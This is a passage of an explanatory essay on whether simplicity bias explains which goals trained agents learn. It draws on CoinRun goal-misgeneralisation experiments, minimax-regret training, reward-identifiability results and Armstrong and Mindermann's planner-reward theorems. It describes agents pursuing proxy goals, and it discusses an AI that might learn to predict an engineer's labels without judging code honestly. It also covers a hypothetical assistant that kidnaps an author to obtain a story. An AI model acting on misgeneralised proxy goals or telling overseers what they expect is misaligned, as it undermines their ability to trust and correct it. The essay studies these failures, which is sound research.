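where "matches" means that the logarithms of the two functions' probabilities differ by no more than ε. If one part in 2^100 of the box matches, C is 100 bits. The tolerance is necessary because the parameters and outputs are real numbers, and an exact match could have no volume at all. Bushnaq's result for N predictions is

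learner's total expected error ≤ C(w*,ε,f) + Nε + reference's total expected error

with all errors in bits. The proof is short. The settings that match the reference start with a share 2^(−C) of the total weight, and they predict every label nearly as well as the reference does. The learner's average includes them, so the probability it gives to the whole series of labels is at least about 2^(−C) times what the reference gives. Taking logarithms turns this factor into a cost of C bits.

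The proof doesn't assume that the inputs come from one source, so the bound would still hold for the whole series if a learner saw a million levels with the coin on the right and then a thousand with it elsewhere. This is an advantage over the PAC-Bayes bound.

The guarantee limits only the total error, so most of the extra C bits could fall on the first few levels after the coin moves. It also applies to a learner that keeps receiving correct labels after the change and can adjust to them, whereas the CoinRun agent had finished training when the researchers recorded its behaviour in the test. A good reference function with a low C shows that a Bayesian learner would soon correct its mistakes, but an agent that has stopped learning may keep making them.

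### Why a smaller input set can lower C

To match the reference, a parameter setting has to agree with it on every input in the set. If we remove some inputs, all the settings that matched before still match, and others may match too. The matching share of the box therefore cannot shrink, so C cannot rise. Bushnaq gives the example of an image classifier that will never receive an image above a certain brightness. Leaving out the brighter images may lower C and so tighten the limit.

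The Boolean network makes the connection with P(f|S) visible. Its answers are plain yes or no, so we can ask for exact agreement. On all 128 inputs, C is then −log2 P(f). On the 64 training inputs it is −log2 P(S), because every setting that fits the training data matches there. The formula for P(f|S) gives

−log2 P(f) = −log2 P(S) − log2 P(f|S)

Suppose the function takes up one part in 2^60 of parameter space, and all the functions that fit the training data together take up one part in 2^25. Then the same network, with the same parameters, has a C of 60 bits on all inputs and 25 bits on the training inputs. The remaining 35 bits specify which of the 2^64 completions the network computes.

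For this reason I think C should usually be larger than a similar quantity from singular learning theory, which requires a low average error on the training distribution. Agreement on every input is normally a stricter requirement than low average error on typical inputs. Bushnaq expects the opposite in one of his closing guesses.

The set of all possible inputs for a video game consists mostly of screens of meaningless static that no player will ever see. Two agents that play identically on every real level would have different phenotypes if they reacted differently to static, and much of C could come from those reactions. Restricting the set to levels that could occur in the game avoids this, but someone then has to decide which levels those are. If they leave out levels where the coin has been moved, C can be the same for "get the coin" and "go right".

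### Does training resemble random sampling?

All of these calculations use random parameters, but people train networks with gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps that reduce the errors on the training examples. The usual form, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), bases each step on a random batch of examples. Applying the theory to trained networks therefore requires the assumption that SGD arrives at a function f with a probability close to P(f|S).

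Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this directly. They typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, each from a new random start, and counted how often each function appeared. Two networks counted as the same function if they gave the same labels on a set of test inputs, which they describe as a coarse-graining. They estimated P(f|S), the probability of each function under random sampling, with Gaussian processes, which are exact for infinitely wide networks. The two sets of probabilities agreed closely for several kinds of network and for data including digits, clothing and film reviews. P(f|S) varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found functions from the tiny group with the highest values.

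The training method and settings such as the batch size also made smaller differences. These hardly matter for explaining why networks learn anything useful, because a factor of ten is negligible next to a factor of 10^100, but they could matter a great deal for which of two similarly complex goals a network learns.

Even the 2018 paper gives a reason for doubt, because the weights' variance after training with SGD was about a tenth of the value Valle Pérez and colleagues had assumed for random sampling. When they used the smaller value, the PAC-Bayes bounds rose above 50%. They suggest that SGD may favour better solutions than random sampling.

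Later studies mostly compare error rates. The "volume hypothesis" holds that, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that also do well on new data take up much more space. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) supports this, reporting that the settings that do badly on new data have much smaller volumes. Peleg and Hein tested the hypothesis by drawing parameters at random until a network made no training errors, and these networks did worse on new data than those trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues estimated the volumes with methods from physics and mostly found that random sampling would do as well as SGD or better.

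Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, point out that Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, while Yang and colleagues used many more. To cover the range in between, they studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. They estimated how many weight settings reach each level of accuracy with a random walk that avoids levels it has already visited often. The table shows test accuracy for their basic network. "Random" is the most common accuracy among settings with no training errors.

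| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

With 30 images, gradient descent is about twice as accurate. The gap generally shrinks with more images, but at 600 it is still 13.5 percentage points for digits and 9.1 for clothing. In some cases it grows instead. For example, for a deeper network on the digits, it grew from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that SGD's own bias matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data grow. This seems reasonable, though nobody knows whether the gap closes at the scale of modern systems.

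Mathematical results are also mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves, for a simple class of networks, that the volume hypothesis fails when a network is wide compared with its depth and holds when it is deep compared with its width. The failure in wide networks is in tension with the close agreement in the 2020 study, which used fairly wide networks, but the two results don't strictly contradict each other because the proof concerns a different setting.

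Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, are sympathetic to the volume hypothesis but consider its strictest form "likely false" for real networks. They prefer a weaker version, in which training chooses between separate regions of good solutions in proportion to their volumes but doesn't sample evenly within each region. Testing the hypothesis directly on a language model is infeasible, because they estimate that a random draw would match the behaviour of Pythia 31M, a very small language model, with a probability of about one in 10^360,000,000.

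For learned goals, the bigger problem is that these studies mainly compared SGD with random sampling on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Pakman and colleagues note that "generalising well" depends on the test data. For example, an agent that always goes right generalises perfectly to new levels with the coin at the right-hand end. SGD and random sampling could give the same results on such levels and still differ in how often they produce an agent that follows the coin when it is moved. The studies also used classifiers with fixed training examples, while an agent's own actions affect which screens it learns from. Experiments that test trained agents in changed environments therefore give more direct evidence about learned goals.

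## Does simplicity predict which goal an agent pursues in new situations?

We can now take the phenotype to be an agent's behaviour on a fixed set of levels where the coin has been moved. Simplicity-bias theory would then predict that, among the policies that do well in training, agents tend to learn those that also behave simply on the new levels. Testing this requires measuring what trained agents do on the new levels and how complex that behaviour is compared with the alternatives. Researchers have put a lot of work into the first measurement.

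### Competent, but for the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than the intended goal. For example, an agent trained to collect a coin might still jump over every obstacle when the coin is moved, but run past the coin. If it started running into walls instead, it would have lost its skills, which is a different failure.

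*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* tests whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some reward function or by a "device" that follows a fixed policy without any goal. A failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns little reward and the first explanation makes its path more probable. Langosco and colleagues tried the test in a small gridworld. For an agent that went to the place where the goal used to be, the negative log probability was 14.1 with a goal and 30 without one, so the goal was the better explanation. For an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the figures were 72 with a goal and 69 without one, so the device was a slightly better explanation.

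A negative log probability is also the length of a description, so this test measures complexity in a sense, but it compares having a goal with having none. Every candidate goal in the gridworld was to reach one particular square, and the test doesn't show whether the old square was a simpler goal than the new one. Langosco and colleagues also warn that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

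Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define the situation in terms of best policies:

- A training environment is *ambiguous* between two goals if both have the same set of best policies under every condition that occurs in training.
- The second goal *diverges substantially* from the first if, under some possible condition, all of its best policies do very badly by the first.
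- An agent *misgeneralises* if it is optimal for the training goal in training and optimal for another goal under new conditions, where it does very badly by the training goal.

CoinRun fits the first two definitions, but the third is strict because it requires perfect play, which no real agent achieves. The definitions also set no threshold for "very badly".

Friedl and colleagues then show that if the environment is ambiguous in this way, and the training method may produce any agent that is optimal in training, the method may produce one that misgeneralises. An agent that always pursues the second goal optimally is also optimal for the first goal in training, so it is among the agents the method may produce. The result doesn't specify how likely each of these agents is, and a bias toward simple policies would make some much more likely than others.

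Their main concern is honesty. Suppose a human engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect without making any mistakes, and an AI system learns from the labels. The system might learn to say whether code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. These two policies give different answers when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. It isn't obvious which policy is simpler, because predicting the engineer requires some model of the engineer's blind spots, but finding subtle bugs requires knowing more about code.

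### What the coin agent learned

The CoinRun agent saw the game as pixels, and its only reward was 10 for getting the coin. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a few of them. In the test, the coin was in a random place the agent could reach.

An agent that ignores the coin will still often bump into it, so a raw success rate is misleading. In a repeat of the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million time steps, *CoinRun* reports that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than from seeking out the coin.

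"Go right" is one of several possible descriptions of the agent's behavior. The agent might instead have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, which was always next to the coin in training. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, so "go right" describes its actions better than "go to the wall".

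However, the network also had a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that picks actions. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. A researcher would therefore describe the phenotype as "move right" based on the agent's actions but as "reach the wall" based on the critic's estimates.

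The agents went for the coin much more often when it was randomly placed in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, describes an agent that trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level and then found it wherever it was placed. In a maze game with cheese in the top right corner, however, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before the agent stopped using the corner as a guide.

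Nobody measured how complex the two behaviours were in these experiments. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may learn a proxy (a goal that matches the intended one in training) because it uses simpler features, and they cite Valle Pérez and colleagues for this. They also suggest that a proxy may give more frequent feedback. In their third game, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, and when keys became plentiful it went out of its way to collect them all. "Collect keys" may be a simpler goal than "open chests", but the agent also succeeds at it more often. Langosco and colleagues say that moving right "appears to be easier for the agent to learn", but they infer this from the agent having learned it, and they could have explained the opposite result the same way if the agent had gone for the coin.

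### How rare must the exceptions be?

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the proxy there can reduce the agent's reward. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also tested 0% and 100%.

Their first theorem explains why a small share of distinguishing levels may not be enough. If rewards are scaled so that the total for a level lies between 0 and 1, a policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on a distinguishing level. When a share α of levels is distinguishing, its average loss is therefore at most α. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best average, it may settle on the proxy whenever α ≤ ε. With 1% distinguishing levels, for example, ignoring the true goal lowers the average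 reward by at most 0.01. Friedl and colleagues assume perfect optimisation, which would rule out the proxy if even one distinguishing level had any chance of coming up.

The theorem shows only that the proxy *can* win. To find out when it does, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three grid games:

- In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze, and the proxy is to go to the corner. Ordinary training produced agents that pursued the proxy until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing.
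- In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. Here about 1% was enough.
- The third is a version of the game with keys and chests, and it again took about 10%.

Training for longer helped a little. In the dish game, agents trained with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, even 1,500 million steps didn't match what most of the paper's alternative methods achieved in 200 million.

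Those alternatives choose levels by regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward. An agent that pursues the proxy has high regret on distinguishing levels, so the method shows it more of them. The strongest version could edit difficult levels and was given the exact best possible reward. It prevented most of the misgeneralisation in all three games, even when only 0.001% of the original levels were distinguishing. A version that estimated the best possible reward did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys. When the method works, the same network learns a different goal because the mix of levels has changed, so more distinguishing levels were enough to overcome any bias toward the proxy.

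But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the threshold differed by a factor of about ten between games. An additional experiment with the dish helps explain the difference. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the dish" are mirror images, and any reasonable measure should give them nearly the same complexity. The agent's input, however, marked the dish's position in six layers and the cheese's in only one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the dish in one layer too, even agents trained on very few distinguishing levels were fairly robust. Adding more layers made ordinary training much more likely to produce an agent that went for the dish.

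This is the paper's clearest evidence about what makes a proxy attractive, because the researchers changed only salience (how strongly a feature stands out in the input) and the result changed. The extra layers contain no new information, so they shouldn't make "go to the dish" a simpler rule. But they do give the network more weights through which the dish can affect its actions. More parameter settings may therefore produce an agent that goes to the dish, and gradient descent may find them sooner. If so, two equally simple phenotypes have very different probabilities, which the theory's upper bound allows but doesn't predict.

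### Colour against shape

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents favour colour or shape when the two conflict. Their agents searched small mazes for an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. There were three colours and four shapes, so 12 possible goals. One agent trained on each goal, and copies of these then trained on a second goal, which gave 108 agents. Each agent later faced all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some in a new colour or shape, for 100 rounds per pair. Training gave an agent that had learned to find red crosses no indication of whether to prefer a blue cross or a red ring.

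The agents still had fairly consistent preferences. Brown and Young gave each object a single score, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agents chose more often in about 90% of the pairs left out of the calculation. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, probably because the maze walls were black too.

To predict the preferences from the training history, Brown and Young built a model with ten hidden variables, compared with the network's 4.8 million parameters. An object's value in the model depends on its colour and shape, and training on a goal raises that goal's value to a fixed level. Other objects gain value according to how similar the network treats them as being. If all values start at zero, then after training on goal g, the value of object h as a share of the goal's own value is

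value of h / value of g = (h · M g) / (g · M g)

The lists g and h use 0s and 1s to mark each object's colour and shape. M is a matrix of similarities between features, and Brown and Young fitted it to the agents' choices. The table below shows the formula's results for their fitted values.

| Goal in training | Same shape, new colour | Same colour, new shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Blue cross: 0.63 | Red plus: 0.29 |
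| Red diamond | Blue diamond: 0.42 | Red plus: 0.73 |

An agent trained on red crosses should therefore go for crosses, while one trained on red diamonds should go for red things. The real agents did this. So agents prefer shape to colour only on average, and the result depends on which shape and which colour.

This may also explain an apparent conflict with earlier work. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Both studies used the same training algorithm and gave their agents pixels as input. If colour were a simpler goal than shape in general, agents should have favoured colour in both studies.

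The order of training had some effect too. An agent that first learned to find red diamonds and then red crosses had a much weaker preference for crosses than one trained only on red crosses. The first agent could already find red crosses by their colour, so there was little pressure to learn their shape. When the two goals had nothing in common, order had no strong effect, although agents kept some of their preference for the first goal.

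Over all 298 agents in the full dataset, including some that trained with distracting objects, the order of the two training stages explains little. Brown and Young's model predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases, compared with 87.1% for a version that ignored the order and 77.3% for one that used only the last stage. This partly fits the random-sampling picture, because P(f|S), the chance that a random network computes f given that it fits the training data S, doesn't depend on the order of the examples. But S would have to include both stages, and the picture can't account for the strong order effects when goals share a feature.

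Brown and Young explain their results by salience and training history. They did not measure the complexity of the competing goals, and it is hard to see how a difference in complexity could explain the results. "Prefer crosses" and "prefer red" are equally short rules once the features have names, so any difference must lie in how hard it is to compute "cross" or "red" from pixels. Black objects suggest that salience and complexity may sometimes be the same thing at that level, since a network that looks for black has to tell the object apart from the walls. But someone would have to measure this before using it as an explanation. The experiments also used only one type of network and one random start per agent.

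The preferences as a whole seem simpler than they had to be. Recording an arbitrary choice for each of the 276 pairs takes 276 bits, whereas recording a ranking of the 24 objects takes about 79. Listing the one pair in ten that the ranking gets wrong brings the total to roughly 210. This rough calculation suggests some regularity in how agents behave in new situations, but it gives no reason to expect one ranking over another, because all rankings of 24 objects take the same number of bits.

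### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments samples random policies or measures the complexity of the competing ones. A direct test could apply the method used for the seven-input networks to a very small game. Researchers would draw random parameters, keep the networks that reach the goal on almost all training levels, move the goal, and count how many networks go to its new location and how many to the old one. They could also write each network's actions on the new levels as a string and compress it. If the theory explains goal misgeneralisation, the more common behaviour should be the more compressible one, and trained agents should show it about as often as the sampled networks do. The dish game would suit this test because adding layers to the input changes what agents learn while leaving the complexity of the two goals about the same. However, random networks almost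 never solve even a simple maze, so it would be difficult to find enough of them to compare.

### An assistant that is asked for a story

In a 2022 forum post, *Bias towards simple functions; application to alignment?*, David Holmes uses the mathematics of simplicity bias to predict how an AI would act. He imagines a future version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, that is asked to tell a story. It could copy one from the internet or kidnap a great author and force them to write one. Some parameter settings that fit all the training data would lead to copying, and others to kidnapping. Holmes predicts that the network will strongly favour copying because the instructions for it take far fewer characters to write down.

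He immediately doubts his own argument. The length of an instruction depends on the language, and "tell me a story" is equally long whichever action Siri takes. If the language is whatever Siri understands, the original problem remains. He suggests instead measuring the message Siri would have to send to its subagents or "kidnapping drones", but doesn't develop the idea.

Comparing two actions is also a problem because the theory's phenotype is a whole function, covering every request anyone might make, and a function's complexity isn't the sum of the complexities of its answers. A short general rule may give an elaborate answer to one request, and avoiding that answer may require an exception that makes the rule longer.

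One commenter similarly objects that it is sometimes simple to build a new agent that does the task, even if explaining what that agent would do is complicated. Holmes replies that a short, precise description of such an agent is already a short program for the task, so the longer explanation is a less efficient description and doesn't matter. Another commenter finds the 2018 bound uninteresting because its proof amounts to specifying the map by its own definition. Holmes agrees about the proof but says he was interested in how close real maps often come to the bound.

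His reply about the new agent is right for Kolmogorov complexity, because only the shortest description counts. But it also removes his reason for expecting Siri to copy a story, because "Get the best possible story by any means" is a short instruction too, and an assistant that followed it might well send out the drones.

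## Why can behaviour mislead about the complexity of the goal behind it?

An assistant that sent out drones to fetch a story would be behaving in a complex way to pursue a goal that fits on one line. The parameter-function map takes parameters to policies, so simplicity-bias theory can assign a complexity to the assistant's behaviour but not to its goal. An argument that training favours simple goals therefore works only if the two complexities rise and fall together, and in some very small examples they don't.

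### A short goal in a large maze

Suppose an agent in a maze of 32 × 32 cells always takes the shortest route to one particular cell. Naming that target takes 10 bits, because there are 2^10 = 1,024 cells. Writing out the agent's policy takes a table that lists one of four moves for every cell. Each move takes 2 bits, so the table takes 2,048 bits.

Most of that information describes the maze. Suppose there is exactly one route between any two cells. From every cell except the target, the table points through the opening that leads toward the target. Together these moves cover all 1,023 openings in the maze, so anyone with the table could redraw the maze. There are roughly 2^1,640 such mazes, so if someone picks one at random, the table holds about 1,650 bits, of which 1,640 specify the maze and 10 specify the goal.

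Game levels usually come from a program, though, and the program may need only a short starting number to produce a level. The table can then be described briefly by the level generator, its starting number, the target and a planner. A planner is a procedure that turns a reward function into a policy, including any errors and biases. Here it is a search for the shortest path. A compressor that gets only the table relies on repeated patterns, of which there are few, so it may well give a figure above 1,650 bits. In such a small maze, the generator and planner could be long enough to cancel much of the saving. But in a maze of a million cells, the table takes about 2 million bits and the target 20, while the two programs are hardly any longer than before.

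The solution to a computer-generated maze can be one of the pseudorandom outputs that the theory has to assume are rare. If a network always receives the same maze, the maze counts as part of the map. A maze picked at random makes the map about as complex as the table, which violates the condition that the map have limited complexity. A maze from a short generator meets that condition, but the compressor greatly overestimates the table's complexity, so the estimated upper bound on the table's probability is far too low.

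An agent's policy for all mazes can be simpler than its behaviour in one of them. A table of the agent's moves in every cell of every possible maze would be extremely long, but the rule "take the shortest path to the top right corner" generates all of it. Dingle and colleagues note more generally that a set can be much less complex than a typical member. A researcher who records an agent in a single maze may therefore measure more complexity than the complete policy has.

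### An elaborate goal in a corridor

An agent in a corridor of 1,024 cells can only move left or right. Every cell gives more reward than the one to its left, and each increase is drawn at random from 1 to 1,024. Writing down this reward function takes about 10,230 bits, 10 for each of the 1,023 increases. The best policy is always to go right, because at every moment this puts the agent in the most rewarding cell it could have reached by then. Written as a table, this policy is 1,024 identical moves, which compress to almost nothing.

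The details of the reward function make no difference to what the agent does in this corridor, but they can matter elsewhere, so its goal is not just to go right. Suppose an agent in cell 500 can either end the game there or jump through a hatch, which ends the game in cell 300 or cell 700 with equal chance. Whether it should jump depends on how the average reward of those two cells compares with the reward of cell 500, which depends on the random increases. Each such choice gives an observer at most one bit, so it would take around ten thousand of them to work out the whole reward function.

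An agent trained only in this corridor would be unlikely to learn such a goal, but one trained elsewhere could already have it and would still behave in the corridor exactly like an agent that just goes right. The training levels in CoinRun are like this corridor, because every goal for which the right-hand end is the best place to be leads to much the same play.

### Many rewards for one policy

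Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that the observed policy is optimal for a large set of reward functions, a problem they call "degeneracy". They suggest picking a reward function that separates the observed policy from the alternatives as widely as possible, but this is a rule of thumb and doesn't guarantee that the agent has that reward function.

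Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling all rewards doesn't change which policy is best, and in a task without an early end, neither does adding the same amount to every reward. A less obvious change is potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show that one can give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, and replace the reward R with

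R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here a is the action, s′ is the state it leads to, and γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over two steps, from s₀ through s₁ to s₂, the additions come to γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)). The potential of the middle state cancels and leaves γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀). On a longer route, the potentials of all the middle states cancel and the last term shrinks toward zero, so the total for every route from the same start changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and the best route stays the best.

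Because the potentials can be anything, they can make the reward function much more complex without changing the best move anywhere. In the maze, giving every cell a random 10-bit potential adds about 10,000 bits to the reward function. The same policy is then optimal for a reward function that takes 10 bits to specify and for another that takes about 10,000.

Ng, Harada and Russell also show that, apart from rescaling, potential shaping is the only change to the rewards that preserves the best policy in every environment. If the environment is fixed, more changes preserve it, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which ones in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. One can assign any value to each state, then set the rewards so that the best moves achieve exactly that value and all other moves fall short of it by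 any amount.

An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its goal than a perfect one. In a common model of noisy behaviour, Boltzmann rationality, the agent chooses better actions more often, with odds that grow exponentially with the difference in value. At one setting of the noise, it chooses an action worth 2 points more about 7.4 times as often as the alternative. The frequencies show how much better one action is than another, whereas a perfect agent's choices show only which is better. Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the scale of the rewards if the observer knows the noise level. The policy still can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by potential shaping or by changes that keep the same average reward for every action.

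These remaining changes can be harmless in one environment and matter a great deal in another. If a move always leads to the same cell in training, behaviour in training puts no limit on the reward for making that move and ending up somewhere else. That reward starts to matter if the environment changes so that the move does lead somewhere else. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for reward functions that may depend on where a move leads. For any expected rewards one chooses in the places where the new environment works differently from the old one, some reward function gives those rewards and still fits the old behaviour perfectly.

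They add that when the agent can reach very different states in the two environments, the reward function that a learning algorithm infers will depend mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in preference among the functions that fit. This applies to levels with a moved coin, which put the agent in states that no training level did. A preference for simple reward functions could determine which one is inferred, but simplicity-bias theory is about policies and doesn't imply such a preference.

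### When the planner is unknown too

So far we have assumed that the agent plans perfectly or makes errors of a known kind. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They are concerned with people, who plan badly in systematic ways, and with AI systems that might try to learn what people want by watching them, but their formal results do not depend on the agent being human.

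They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where p is a planner and R is a reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, p(R) = π. A pair is compatible with a policy if it produces that policy. They also assume the easiest case for the observer, who already knows the environment and what the agent would do in every state. Further observation can't help, so the only remaining task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

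Their first theorem is that, for every policy π and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. For example, someone who collects stamps all day might love stamps, or might hate them and be very bad at avoiding them.

Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show how harmful this ignorance could be. For any policy an AI system adopts on a person's behalf, there is some reward function under which the policy's regret (its shortfall from the best possible reward) is at least half of the largest regret possible. The observer can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour.

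Most of the paper explains why Occam's razor doesn't solve this problem. One might expect a preference for simple pairs to rule out the explanation that the agent hates stamps and is systematically wrong about how to avoid them, because it seems needlessly complicated.

### The simplest pairs

Three odd pairs are compatible with any policy π:

- The planner ignores the reward function and follows π, and the reward is zero everywhere.
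- The planner is greedy, meaning that it takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for doing what π would do and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π would do and 0 for anything else.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. The table shows them for the maze, plus two other pairs. With the maze given, the assumed lengths are 500 bits for a shortest-path program and 10 bits for the target. The table's figures leave out the few bits needed to join the pieces.

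| Planner | Reward function | Planner alone | Reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the shortest path to the reward | 1 for entering the target | 500 bits | 10 bits |
| Follow π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | 510 bits | almost none |
| Take the best-paid next move | 1 for every move that π makes | a few bits | 510 bits |
| Take the worst-paid next move | −1 for every move that π makes | a few bits | 510 bits |
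| Reverse the sign of the reward, then take the shortest path | −1 for entering the target | 500 bits | 10 bits |

All five pairs produce the same 1,024 moves and have almost the same total complexity, but the complexity of the reward function ranges from nearly zero to 510 bits.

It may seem surprising that "1 for every move that π makes" takes only 510 bits, when the full table of moves takes 2,048. The reason is that the reward function can contain the shortest-path program and the target, run them, and reward whatever move comes out. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that degenerate pairs are always among the simplest uses the same trick:

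1. Take the shortest program for any pair (p, R) that is compatible with π.
2. Add an instruction to apply p to R. The program now produces π.
3. Add an instruction that turns π into one of the three degenerate pairs, for example by attaching a zero reward function and a planner that always returns π.

The new program is longer than the old one only by the added instructions. If these take at most c bits, no compatible pair can be more than c bits simpler than the degenerate ones (their Proposition 7).

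The condition on c depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language c-reasonable if none of the conversions in their proofs adds more than c bits. They rely on intuition to decide which values of c are low enough, but they argue that ordinary languages should be c-reasonable for a low c, since the greedy planner, for instance, needs little more than a loop and a comparison. This seems right, because only a strange language would need many extra bits to run a program and attach a zero to the result.

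The last pair in the table comes from a separate result, Proposition 8. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function and then does what p would do. The two reversals in (−p, −R) cancel, so it always produces the same policy as (p, R). In a c-reasonable language, the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most c. An agent that wants to reach the target and plans well therefore has almost the same complexity as one that wants to avoid the target but plans as if it wanted to reach it.

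If the extra minus signs add five bits, and each additional bit halves a pair's prior probability, the sensible pair is 32 times as likely as its opposite. But a preference this small depends partly on the programming language, and another language could remove or reverse the five-bit difference.

Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Counting running time as well as program length seems to penalise the greedy pair, because its planner has to run π once for every possible action. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't penalise the first degenerate pair, which takes about as long to run as π. The greedy pairs also avoid the penalty if the planner receives the program for the reward function and can take a shortcut. Limiting the complexity of only one component fails because each degenerate pair has a trivial planner or a trivial reward function. Requiring both components to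 have similar complexity would exclude all three pairs, but it would still allow a combination that uses the first pair in half of the states and the second in the other half.

### What remains a conjecture about people

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the theorem and the two propositions, given a reasonable language. These results show that simplicity can't exclude the degenerate pairs or determine the sign of the reward function. They also make a stronger conjecture, that a split of human behaviour that people would accept as reasonable isn't close to being one of the simplest. If so, a search for the simplest pair would lead away from the right answer.

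They have three main arguments. First, a reasonable split has to include a lot of information about human error. In one experiment, people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals, and even within one person after hearing an argument, so any particular split contains many choices that the behaviour doesn't determine. Third, people have been trying to explain human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method.

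These arguments are weaker than the proofs. They make it plausible that a reasonable pair is complex, but the conjecture requires the pair to be more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour. If people have something like desires and a flawed way of pursuing them, the shortest program for their behaviour might use both, just as the shortest description of the planets' future positions probably uses the law of gravity and their starting positions. The reasonable pair would then be as simple as any other.

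One argument for the conjecture is that the reasonable pair must contain information that a program for the behaviour doesn't need. It has to imply that paying more because of one's social security number is a mistake, while paying more for better chocolate isn't. Each degenerate pair implies something simpler, either that the agent never errs or that it errs at every step. Unless there is a short way to calculate people's mistakes from their behaviour, the extra information takes extra bits. Nobody has found one, but this is weak evidence that none exists.

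The comparison with planets also raises the worry that the argument proves too much, since physicists use Occam's razor even though the history of the universe could be split into an empty starting state and a law that simply lists every event. The choice of split hardly matters for predicting what happens, because every compatible split gives the same events, but it matters a great deal when someone keeps one half and replaces the other. Giving the −R from the last row of the table to a good planner, for example, would produce an agent that avoids the target. Predictions about how a trained system would act if it became better at planning carry the same risk, because they keep the supposed goal and improve the planner.

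### What the complexity of behaviour does limit

Write M for the environment. A program that contains the environment, the planner and the reward function can produce the policy with one more instruction, so

K(π) ≤ K(p, R, M) + O(1)

The planner, the reward function and the environment together are therefore at least as complex as the policy's true complexity, up to a constant. In the maze, the environment accounts for 1,640 of the 1,650 bits, so leaving it out would be a mistake.

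The inequality gives no lower bound on the complexity of the reward function alone, since a zero reward and a planner that follows π can produce any behaviour. It also gives no upper bound on the complexity of the reward function or the pair. In the corridor, for example, the policy takes a few bits and the reward function takes more than ten thousand. Proposition 7 shows that the simplest pair that fits a policy is about as complex as the policy itself, given the environment. Some simple pair can therefore explain any simple behaviour, but the agent may have a different pair.

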